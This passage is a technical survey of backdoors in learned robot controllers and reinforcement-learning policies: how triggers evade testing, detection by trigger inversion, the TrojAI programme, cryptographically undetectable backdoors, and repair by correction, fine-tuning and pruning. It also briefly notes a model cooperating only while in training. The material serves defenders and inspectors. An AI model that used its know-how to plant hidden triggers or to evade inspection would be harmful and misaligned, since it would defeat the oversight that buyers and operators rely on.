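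*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision. The team reported these to the developers, and the results became part of the certification case. The team also used a variant to look for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the existing system, and the comparison gave them more confidence in the new design. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that a solver based on deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than a tree search and reached more likely failures.

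If the solver finds nothing, the tester cannot use the 3/n bound, because the solver chose its runs based on earlier results and they aren't independent draws from the operational profile. A better solver might also have found something.

### When there is no near miss

A solver searching for a collision between two aircraft can measure its progress by how close they pass, since a pass at 200 metres is closer to a collision than one at 2,000. A sharp trigger may provide no such measure. If a robot behaves normally until its position, heading and goal all match the trigger, a test that meets two of these conditions looks no closer to activating it than one that meets none.

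If each matching condition changed the wheel speeds a little, a tester could look for the conditions one at a time, with about 1,200 draws for the position, 106 for the heading and 1,200 for the goal. That makes roughly 2,500 draws instead of 17 million. Without those partial changes, a solver or a cross-entropy search can't detect partial matches to build on, so it does no better than chance. It may do worse, because a score based on distance to the shelves steers the search towards ordinary collisions and away from the trigger.

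Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that conventional software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than too much of some identifiable stress, so testers cannot assume that a small change in the input has a small effect. Neural networks are usually continuous functions, and their outputs change more smoothly than those of hand-written conditions, but the change can still be so steep that test inputs rarely fall within the range where it happens. The published robot is a fairly easy case because its multiplier already strays from 1 outside the square, which may give a search a slope to follow. Search methods designed for backdoors try to obtain such a slope from the network itself.

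### The attacker chooses the input

Even a test of 17 million draws with no failures bounds only how often the controller fails under the operational profile. An attacker who knows the trigger and can produce it doesn't have to draw from that profile, and can make the controller fail on the first attempt even though the bound still holds for inputs drawn from the profile.

With the three-part trigger, the probability of failure in a given situation depends on what the attacker can set. The other conditions remain random.

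| What the attacker can set | Probability that the trigger is present |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 5.76 million |
| The goal | 1 in 14,400 |
| The goal and the heading | 1 in 400 |
| The goal, the heading and the position | 1 |

The first row still applies to the attacker in the shop, who has to wait for the trigger to come up in the robot's ordinary work. Testing does limit the damage in that case, but a large fleet will meet the trigger much sooner than a single robot would. If the fleet's robots together meet 100,000 independent situations a day, the trigger occurs somewhere about once every two months.

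For the other rows, the person approving the controller needs to know which inputs an outsider can influence. A claim that holds for any value the attacker chooses requires a proof over the full range of those inputs, or a test of every value if there are few enough. Restricting access also reduces an outsider's chances. If only authenticated staff can set goals, an outsider who can still turn the robot to the right heading has to wait until the position and goal both match the trigger by chance, which happens in 1 in 160,000 situations instead of 1 in 400. The chance remains 1 in 400 for a member of staff who planted the trigger or a supplier with remote access.

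## Inspecting a finished policy for a backdoor

A supplier who planted a backdoor knows which input activates it, so a buyer has good reason to search for that trigger before accepting the controller. Ordinary tests would find it only by chance. The inspector's search methods depend on whether the supplier provides the network's weights or only lets the inspector send inputs and read the commands it returns. They also depend on whether the inspector has a simulator and other models for comparison.

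### What each kind of access permits

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor without running the suspect model. An inspector who has the model's weights and a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, can look for statistical differences between the two groups and check which group the suspect resembles. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, describes the method as fast and best suited to small models.

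Many controllers, like the shop robot's, are small enough for an engineer to train a large number of backdoor-free copies with little compute. Backdoored copies for the collection are harder to supply, because the inspector can only plant the kinds of backdoor they have thought of.

In trigger inversion, the inspector searches for an input change that would make the suspect policy switch behaviour, then tests it. This requires no backdoored models for comparison. Four methods apply trigger inversion to policies trained by reinforcement learning: *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026).

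| What the inspector has | Suitable method | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and sound and backdoored models for comparison | Weight analysis | A suspicion score |
| Policy, value network and a clean simulator | BIRD | A candidate trigger and a repaired policy |
| Policy, and recordings from a place where the trigger may have occurred | SHINE | A candidate trigger and a repaired policy |
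| Queries, and a simulator in which the inspector controls the opponent | PolicyCleanse or Plan2Cleanse | A candidate sequence of opponent moves |
| Queries only | Ordinary tests | A bound on the failure rate |

Many training programs produce the value network in the second row alongside the policy. It estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The machine doesn't need it to operate, so a buyer may have to ask for it. Repairing a policy with PolicyCleanse also requires the policy's weights. Some detectors, such as *PolicyGuard* (2026), instead check each step while the policy is running.

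### How trigger inversion works on a classifier

The best-known early method is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which inspects image classifiers. It looks for a label that a suspiciously small change can produce on any picture. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels any picture with a small white square in the corner as the digit 4. A change the size of that square is enough to get every picture labelled 4, whereas getting every picture labelled 7 takes a much larger change.

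It describes a possible trigger by a mask m, which determines how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern Δ, which gives the new colours. Applied to a picture x, they produce

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For each label in turn, a program searches for the smallest mask, with a matching pattern, that makes the classifier assign that label to all the pictures. This gives one candidate trigger per label. The program then compares their sizes. If δ_{∀→t} is the smallest change that turns every picture into label t, and |T_t| is the size of the planted trigger, a backdoor for label t should show up as

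$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\ne t}\ \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

If one candidate trigger is much smaller than the rest, the inspector treats it as a real trigger and its label as the attacker's target. The inspector needs the model and a set of correctly labelled pictures. The comparison also assumes that most labels are not backdoor targets, since otherwise no candidate would stand out.

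### Why it doesn't carry over to a controller

The shop robot's policy has no list of labels to go through, but an inspector could divide each of its two wheel speeds into 100 levels. That gives 10,000 possible targets, each of which needs its own search. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers with 256 bins each, which gives about 7·10¹⁶ possible targets.

Comparing the sizes of input changes would fail to identify a backdoor in a controller even with enough computing power. In a classifier, a tiny change that turns every picture into a 4 is suspicious in itself. But a sound controller normally responds to small input changes with slightly different commands, such as new wheel speeds when the goal moves slightly, and whether a change of command is dangerous depends on where the machine ends up.

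The trigger may also be a series of moves whose length the inspector doesn't know. Guo and colleagues point out that this makes the search space far larger than for a picture, especially if the moves are continuous.

Atari policies choose from a short list of actions, so Neural Cleanse can at least run on them. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that a backdoored policy for the game Breakout scored 22.93 without the trigger and 16.25 in an environment where the trigger sometimes appeared. After repair with Neural Cleanse, the policy scored 8.22 and 6.45 in the same two settings, so the repair lowered its score more than the trigger had.

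### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

PolicyCleanse is made for contests between two simulated robots, where an opponent's moves can be the trigger, as in BackdooRL. The inspector needs access to the simulator and the suspect policy's rewards, but not to its weights or value network.

A program trains a new opponent by reinforcement learning while the suspect policy stays frozen. In the first phase of each run, the opponent acts for a fixed number of steps, 10 against human-shaped robots and 40 against four-legged ones, and at each step earns the negative of the suspect's reward. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's further losses:

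$$R_{sum} = -\sum_{t\ge N} R_T(t)$$

Here N is the step at which the opponent stops and R_T is the suspect's reward. The wait is needed because a triggered robot usually takes a while to fail. A trigger counts as discovered when a four-legged robot has a loss far outside the normal range or a human-shaped robot falls. The opponent receives a bonus for a discovery and a penalty otherwise, so over many runs it learns moves that make the suspect fail.

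The outcome depends on the starting conditions, so the inspector repeats the search from several random starts. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four contests. Searching from one start exposed about 80% of the backdoored agents in three of the contests, and searching from three exposed them all. Payloads that made the robot stand still or move at random were harder to find than those that made it fail quickly. In the worst case reported for four-legged robots, 11.6% of starts led to a trigger within 2,000 training iterations. At that rate, an inspector would need 25 starts for a 95% chance of finding it, if the starts are independent.

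The search found no triggers in the sound agents, but with 50 sound agents per contest, the zero-failure upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still about 6%.

One of the four contests is the runner-and-blocker game, in which a blocker learned to lie on the ground to defeat a runner that had no backdoor. A search for harmful opponents could therefore find a weakness that nobody planted. Guo and colleagues report checking that their recovered triggers were not general weaknesses of this kind. Limiting the opponent to ten moves probably also helps, because it leaves little time to exploit an ordinary weakness.

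### BIRD: asking the value network

BIRD uses a trace that many attacks leave. An attacker who plants a backdoor by falsifying rewards also trains the value network to predict high reward when the trigger is present. The real environment does not give that reward. A change to the input that raises the predicted reward and lowers the actual reward is therefore a good candidate for the trigger.

The search looks for a change Δ to the measurements s that maximises the value network's estimate Q:

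$$\max_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,Q(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta))\,\big]$$

Penalties for large or scattered changes steer the search towards compact patches. The inspector then runs the policy in the clean simulator with and without the change. If η̄ is the average actual reward and η_max the largest possible difference in reward, the result is

$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta)-\bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{max}}$$

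BIRD classifies the policy as backdoored if φ is −0.9 or lower, an almost complete collapse in reward. In a sound policy, the same search should find a change that improves the reward or has little effect on it.

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on Atari games, contests between simulated robots and a cooperative StarCraft task. In each case they trained five backdoored and five sound policies and gave the result as an F1 score. With TP for the backdoored policies found, FN for those missed and FP for false alarms, this is

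$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

They also tried a version that used the size of the candidate trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, instead of the loss of reward.

| Task | F1, loss of reward | F1, trigger size |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert (Atari) | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| StarCraft | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| Runner and blocker | 0.667 | 0.263 |

With five policies of each kind, a detector that flagged every policy as backdoored would score 0.667, and BIRD's result for the runner and blocker is no better than that. The scores for trigger size are even lower. This is odd because the team says it tuned the size threshold for the best result, and a threshold high enough to flag every policy would have scored 0.667.

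The number of false alarms also varies between tests. In Space Invaders, BIRD scored 1.0 with a 3 by 3 trigger, so it raised no false alarms. With a 5 by 5 trigger it scored 0.833, which corresponds to two false alarms if the score comes from a single pass over the ten policies. Both tests used the same five sound policies, and BIRD judges each policy separately. The difference therefore presumably comes from randomness in the search, so an inspector should run BIRD more than once.

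The repair works better than one would expect from the detection figures. BIRD resets the weights of the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the candidate trigger to zero. It then retrains the policy with that trigger present and correct rewards, while keeping its ordinary behaviour close to the original. In Qbert, this raised the average score with the attacker's real trigger from 150 to 12,694 and barely changed the score without it. With ordinary fine-tuning, the triggered score reached only 173. The reset matters because the candidate rarely matches the real trigger exactly. In StarCraft, the repaired policy won 90.7% of its triggered games, compared with 6.7% for a policy repaired without the reset.

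*Plan2Cleanse* later applied BIRD's repair to policies with a SleeperNets backdoor, a newer attack, and also got good results in Pong and Breakout. The repair used about 30,000 to 50,000 simulator steps per game, far fewer than training a policy from scratch.

BIRD has less evidence to use when the attacker didn't falsify rewards. An attacker who changes a few weights after training can leave the value network untouched, and a controller that learned by imitation, like the shop robot's, may have no value network. A supplier could also provide a clean value network with a backdoored policy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

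### SHINE: working back from failures

Buyers often can't be sure that a simulator is clean, and most can't build their own for something like city traffic. SHINE therefore starts from recordings of the policy running in an environment that the attacker may have tampered with.

Inspection starts by finding the steps that most affected each recorded run's outcome. A program fits a model that predicts a run's total reward from its individual steps, and gives each step a weight. In runs that went badly, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

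To find the measurements that drove the policy's actions at those steps, the program then hides as many measurements as it can while keeping the action nearly the same. The measurements left visible are the ones the policy reacted to, and their average values over all the suspicious steps form the candidate trigger.

Finally, the program retrains the policy with the candidate present. To protect ordinary performance, it limits how far the new policy π̂ may depart from the old policy π in clean states. Yuan and colleagues prove that this also limits the change in expected total reward η:

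$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\hat\pi)| \le C\,\max_{s}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and C is a constant. They also argue that total reward in the tampered environment can only improve. But both results concern total reward averaged over many runs, and a payload that occurs once in 100,000 runs hardly affects that average, so neither proves that the backdoor is gone.

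Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE on three types of attack in seven environments and report that it outperformed earlier defences. An inspector can apply SHINE to any policy, and they report that it doesn't impair policies without a backdoor, so a false alarm is less of a problem than with a method that rejects policies. But the *Plan2Cleanse* team could not reproduce the published Atari results, even after using the official code and exchanging several emails with SHINE's first author. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, a buyer should not rely on SHINE alone.

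The method also can't find a trigger that never occurred in the recordings. This makes it poorly suited to acceptance testing, when the attacker has a strong incentive to keep the trigger from appearing. It could be much more useful after an accident, if the operator kept the sensor data.

### Plan2Cleanse: detection as planning

Plan2Cleanse looks for the same kind of opponent moves as PolicyCleanse but doesn't train an opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from Go programs, which tries out possible moves in a simulator and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Here a promising move is one that costs the suspect policy reward. The search tries to solve

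$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,(-R_t)\right]$$

where a₁ to a_T are the opponent's moves, R_t is the suspect's reward at step t, and γ is a factor of at most 1 that gives later losses less weight.

Each round of the search follows a path of earlier moves to a state it hasn't fully explored and adds a new move there. Moves are continuous, so the program can't list them all. With a set probability it picks one at random from the whole range. Otherwise it picks one that lies closer to the best move so far than to any other move already tried in that state. The simulator carries out the move and the suspect's response, then plays on for a few steps. The program records the loss and updates the estimate Q̂ for each move that led there:

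$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow -R_t+\gamma\,\max_{a}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

The method keeps the suspect policy's worst outcome instead of an average, since one sequence that works is enough. At the end, it replays the best sequences to check whether they reliably cause the failure.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with PolicyCleanse and with random moves. They used two robot contests and a simulated mobile phone network, in which a policy assigns phones to base stations and one malicious phone sends the trigger. In the network, they tested backdoors that responded to their trigger nearly always, moderately often or rarely. They ran each search from 500 random starts, with at most 1,000 episodes per run. The table gives the share of runs that found a working trigger.

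| Search | Four-legged robot | Human-shaped robot | Network, responds nearly always | Network, moderately often | Network, rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 58.6% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5% | 60.9% | 94.9% | 48.4% | 12.1% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse clearly outperforms PolicyCleanse when the backdoor is hard to trigger. It also needed fewer simulator steps to find a trigger, averaging 46 for the humanoid robot and 384 for the four-legged one, while PolicyCleanse averaged 765 and 1,296. The team that developed Plan2Cleanse did the comparison, but they ran PolicyCleanse with the same number of episodes and got a result in line with its originally published curve.

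The four-legged robot is a weak test of PolicyCleanse, because random moves found the trigger in more than half of the runs and PolicyCleanse did hardly any better. A determined attacker would choose a much narrower trigger, such as the shop robot's three-part one, which may give the tree search no near misses to guide it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rare triggers may go undetected and suggest repeating the search from other starting points.

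The detection program found no triggers in clean models, but for Atari games, where the trigger is a patch in the image, the margin was thin. The program divides each frame into a 7 by 7 grid and paints over one cell at a time. A cell gets a vote when it is the only one that changes the chosen action. In 1,000 frames, the cell with the real trigger got between 14 and 60 votes, depending on the pattern, while one cell of the clean model got 9. The Atari version also needs frames in which the trigger is already visible, and the team had put it into a tenth of them. It can therefore locate a trigger in a suspicious recording, but can't discover one that doesn't appear in the inspector's frames.

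All four methods have been shown to work only in games and simulations. No published test has used a physical machine or a vision-language-action model, for which the inspector would have to search over images and instructions together.

### Payloads that leave the reward intact

These methods detect a backdoor mainly by the drop it causes in the policy's reward, but an attacker can choose a payload that causes no drop. PNAct, the backdoor that makes a robot drive through hazard zones on its way to the goal, is designed to keep the reward high. A payload that loses half of the achievable reward would also go undetected under BIRD's threshold.

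The shop robot's tenfold speed is another example, since on a straight path it only gets the robot to the charger sooner. If the robot were rewarded for arriving quickly, the backdoor would increase its reward. Vyas and colleagues also report that their attack on finished weights evaded two leading defences.

Chen and colleagues reply that the inspector can replace the reward in the search with any measure of harm, such as a fall or a broken safety rule. For the PNAct robot, the measure would be the penalty for entering hazard zones, and for the shop robot, its speed near the charger. This is probably the best use of the method, but the inspector can only search for harms they have listed.

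If a controller imitates a known rule, the search could instead look for the largest disagreement with that rule. This would flag both of the shop robot's payloads without requiring a list of harms. Few learned controllers have such a rule to compare against, and two independently trained policies often disagree for harmless reasons.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it raises the alarm for 95% of backdoored models, and it raises a false alarm for 5% of sound ones. Among 100,000 models there are 100 with a backdoor, of which it flags 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound models. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

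$$\frac{95}{95+4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

If one in 1,000 policies has a backdoor, about 98% of the detector's alarms are false. That rate is an assumption, because nobody knows how common backdoors are, and the result depends heavily on it. If the buyer has other grounds for suspicion and puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten before inspection, an alarm raises it to 68%. Inspection is therefore more informative for a policy of doubtful origin than as a routine check on every policy.

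A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, a model that both flag has a 27% chance of being backdoored. But two searches for a loss of reward are unlikely to have independent errors, since a policy with a real weakness but no backdoor could set off both.

Reducing false alarms is more effective. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be correct. Showing that a detector's rate is this low requires testing it on about 3,000 sound models without a false alarm, by the same calculation as for failure-free tests. PolicyCleanse used 50 sound models per contest and BIRD used five per task, far too few to show this.

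If the detector does not flag the policy, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. This applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the detector catches 95% of the time. For a payload that leaves the reward intact, the sensitivity may be close to zero, in which case a negative result leaves the chance at about one in 1,000.

Trigger inversion has an advantage over weight analysis because it produces a candidate trigger that the inspector can test. The inspector can easily replay the candidate in a simulator and dismiss it if nothing dangerous happens. If the machine does something dangerous, the buyer has a reason to reject or restrict the controller, whether or not anyone planted the trigger.

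### Seven years of TrojAI

The TrojAI programme provides the largest body of experience to compare with these individual studies. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and test teams evaluated them on models that the research teams couldn't study beforehand. The US standards institute NIST ran a public leaderboard. The models included image classifiers, language models and policies trained by reinforcement learning. From 2022, the programme also covered removing backdoors.

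Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, though it takes a lot of computing. Weight analysis got much worse on large, complex models because the backdoor's effect on the weights became statistically insignificant. Techniques that worked for images often failed for language, and the teams needed significant work to adapt them. A detector with a good record on classifiers may therefore not work on a controller.

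Members of one TrojAI team trained a classifier on reinforcement learning agents labelled as clean or backdoored, to estimate the probability that a new agent is backdoored. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, this method needs the new agent's weights and clean data as well as the labelled agents, so it suits an organisation that inspects many similar policies better than a buyer with only one.

The programme also found that models often develop triggers that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". They say some of the detection methods can help find and fix these flaws, which is a good reason to search even when the supplier is trustworthy.

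They are less hopeful about repair than BIRD's figures would suggest. They describe complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair. BIRD's results don't contradict this, since its tests measured whether the repaired policy resisted one known trigger, and a real inspector doesn't know how many triggers there are. For large language models, they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. This is a concern for vision-language-action models, which are built on similar networks.

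Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is sufficient. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, input filtering during operation, ordinary computer security and continuous monitoring. They also recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. If an inspection confirms a planted trigger, rejecting the controller is safer than repairing it, because the supplier may have planted a second trigger.

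## Limits of detection, and removing a backdoor without finding it

When a search for a trigger finds nothing, a longer search or a better method might still find one. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that detecting some backdoors would take more computation than anyone can realistically do. Later work showed that the buyer of a model can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Most practical repairs have to work this way, since the buyer rarely knows the trigger.

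### A trigger that works like a signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret key and a public key. The owner of the secret key can compute a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't forge one in a realistic time.

Goldwasser and colleagues add such a check to a finished model. One part of each input serves as the message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the added component replaces the model's output with the one the attacker wants. Otherwise the output stays the same. In a camera image, the signature could sit in the last bits of the pixel values, where nobody would see it.

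A tester who sends inputs and reads outputs would have to forge a signature to notice any difference between the backdoored model and the original. Even with the backdoored model's weights, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two differ. "Efficient" here means the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof covers any model and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Captured triggers don't help the defender make new ones, because a signature for one message is useless for another.

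The construction doesn't hide the check. An inspector who reads the weights might recognise it, and comparing the model with the original would expose it. But for some signature schemes the check fits in a four-layer network, so it may not stand out in a large model.

### Hidden even from someone who reads the weights

For some kinds of network, reading the weights doesn't help detect a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, where the training program draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed program on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. Adding a matching secret vector to any input then flips the network's yes-or-no answer.

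Let h be an honestly trained network, h̃ a backdoored one and A any efficient test that receives all the weights and the training data. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where negl(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the problem size n grows. Every efficient test therefore raises the alarm almost equally often for both networks. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, called lattices, are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. For another type, the proof rests on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

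This backdoor uses the same secret vector for every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can trigger the backdoor too. The signature version doesn't have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could combine the advantages of both constructions in an ordinary training procedure.

A third party who reruns the training with the supplier's random numbers will reproduce the backdoor. The buyer can prevent this by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the supplier used them. Existing cryptographic methods for such proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself.

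### What this means for a controller

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't rule out detecting practical ones. Trigger inversion has found many of the backdoors that researchers planted in policies. The proof that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who reads the weights doesn't cover a typical controller, which has trained hidden layers and continuous outputs. The signature construction applies more easily to controllers, because the component it adds can output wheel speeds as well as labels.

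An attacker still needs room in the input for the signature and precise control over the input's bits. The shop robot's five numbers hold 320 bits in the usual 64-bit format, while a common type of signature alone takes 512. A camera image has enough room, but a printed patch seen through a lens in changing light won't reproduce exact bits. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could help the trigger tolerate small changes. Even so, the attacker would probably need digital access to the sensor data, and authenticating the link between camera and controller would block much of that access.

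Such a trigger also practically never occurs by chance, so it matters if someone might sabotage the machine but adds almost nothing to the risk of accidental failure.

The theorems imply that an inspector can't establish from tests and weights that an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor, so a certificate should name the kinds of backdoor the inspector looked for. The same limit applies to some proofs of robustness. A backdoored network can be indistinguishable from one whose output no small input change can flip, so no efficient method can reliably tell which one is robust.

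### Backdoors planted only through training data

An outsider who can only contribute poisoned data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such a person can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but computationally hard to reconstruct. The proof assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, which are the responses the model is trained to give.

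If an attacker can use ordinary training on labelled examples to teach a model when to switch its behaviour, a defender can learn the same rule that way. With as many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, the defender can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the backdoored model does. It follows that the attacker's training can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

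Kaneko tested this on four language models, with triggers hidden in sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacked models separated new triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. In the other version, a secret key mixed all 16 numbers. Both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

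For a robot, the closest case is a contributor who records wrong commands whenever the trigger is in view. The theorem doesn't cover someone who alters the weights or chooses the random numbers. It also doesn't help a defender who has no examples of the trigger, as is usual before an accident. In a further test, Kaneko used trigger inversion to obtain examples from the attacked model. This worked well when the trigger was a single text string, or two that had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

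### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still recognise it during operation. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a sound function f with yes-or-no outputs. Chance then picks a trigger x* from D, and the attacker replaces f with a function f* of the same class such that

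$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

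In the winning method, the defender trains a new model on a sample of the suspect function's own outputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered ones. The new model then predicts the output for the current input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender treats the input as a trigger.

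The shop robot gives rough numbers, if we ignore that its outputs are continuous. Its three-part trigger occurs in one of 5.76 million situations, which allows samples of about 1.15 million. If d equals the clone's roughly 100,000 weights, which is probably too low, the proof limits the defender's error to about 26%, compared with 50% for guessing. The published trigger covers 0.25% of positions, so the samples could contain only about 80 examples and the bound becomes useless. This method recognises rarer triggers more reliably, even though they are harder to find by testing.

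The general method also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no fast defence for general programs of moderate size. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and behave identically.

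Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. A change that affects very few inputs must sit at the end of a long branch, so the defender only has to count the questions the tree used for the current input. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, but it is still a good argument for using a simple type of controller where one is adequate.

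The weakest assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. The shop robot's attacker chose the charging point deliberately, and no one chooses a trigger that arises without being planted. Christiano and colleagues are interested in the defence because a model might learn to cooperate only while it appears to be in training. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying for that case because learning produced the fault.

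### Correcting the output without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove a backdoor's effects without detecting the backdoor. It works when the correct outputs follow a simple pattern and the suspect model is right on most inputs. The defender ignores the model's answer to the current input and instead calculates one from the model's answers to other, random inputs.

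The shop robot is a convenient example, because at a fixed heading its hand-written rule is linear in the robot's position and the goal. Suppose the robot is 5 cm from the charger and heading straight for it. The rule gives a forward speed of 1 cm per second, but the tenfold payload raises it to 10. The defender can instead ask the network for its command at 1 m and at 3 m from the charger, where the speeds are 20 and 60 cm per second. If x and x' are these situations, at distances r and r' from the current one, the straight line through both answers gives

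$$y^* = \frac{r'f(x)-r\,f(x')}{r'-r} = \frac{2.95\cdot 20-0.95\cdot 60}{2} = 1$$

The full method draws many random pairs of points on lines through the current situation and takes the median result. Each point on its own is spread evenly over all possible situations. An attacker who wants to preserve ordinary performance can corrupt only a few of those situations. Here the trigger square would affect about one pair in 200.

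Extrapolation magnifies ordinary errors. If the network is off by 1 cm per second in opposite directions at the two points, the result can be off by almost 2 cm per second. For n input numbers, the guarantee requires the model to be about 20n times as accurate on most inputs as the corrected output needs to be. Position and goal together make four numbers, so the factor is 80. For polynomials the factor grows much faster. The queries in this example all use the same heading, so a trigger that covered every position at that heading would also defeat the method.

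Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method that produces an entire clean model for some functions of binary inputs, including shallow decision trees. No such method can always use fewer resources than retraining, because when the correct outputs follow no pattern, answers to other inputs give no information about the correct output for the current one. Most camera-based controllers have no known pattern that the method could rely on, so it is of little direct use for them.

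The 2022 paper proposed a simpler correction, which averages the model's outputs over small random changes to the input. This works only if the averaging reaches well beyond the region the attacker corrupted. At the centre of the shop robot's trigger square, every position within 5 cm is still inside the square, so an average over those positions is as wrong as the single output. A wider average would reach past the edge, but in most controllers it would also blur commands that need to differ from place to place.

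### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning on trusted data, the easiest repair to try, adjusts the weights to reduce errors on clean examples. If the trigger never occurs in those examples, training does not directly penalise the payload, and the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes. This fits Huang and colleagues' test on a vision-language-action model, where the attack kept most of its success after fine-tuning.

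In theory, fine-tuning can leave a network unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. The converted network corrects for a change to any single weight, so no small adjustment appears to improve it. A buyer would at least notice that training left every weight unchanged. To avoid suspicion, an attacker would have to protect only the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues did something closer to this when they planted their backdoor in the parts of a model that change least.

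Pruning tries to remove neurons that a backdoor may use only when the trigger is present. The buyer runs the controller on clean inputs, records how active each neuron is, and removes the least active ones until ordinary performance starts to fall. Brief fine-tuning can then restore some of the lost performance. The shop robot's added network probably contains neurons used only for the trigger, since its multiplier stays near 1 almost everywhere.

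The result of pruning depends heavily on the clean recordings. If they include a trip to the charger, pruning keeps the backdoor's neurons because they are active. If they leave out emergency stops, pruning may remove the neurons that handle those, and a test on ordinary trips won't reveal the loss. Developers therefore need to test the specific controller, including in rare but legitimate situations, to measure how often the attack still succeeds and how much performance was lost.

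A backdoor also doesn't need dormant parts. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with n on-off inputs that differs from a sound one on a single combination of inputs. With 30 inputs, that is one case in about a billion. Yet on random inputs, every logic gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight, so a search for inactive gates would find nothing. A neural network need not be built this way, but the example shows that pruning can't be guaranteed to remove every backdoor.

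BIRD's repair avoids some of these problems, but only if its search has already found a good candidate trigger.

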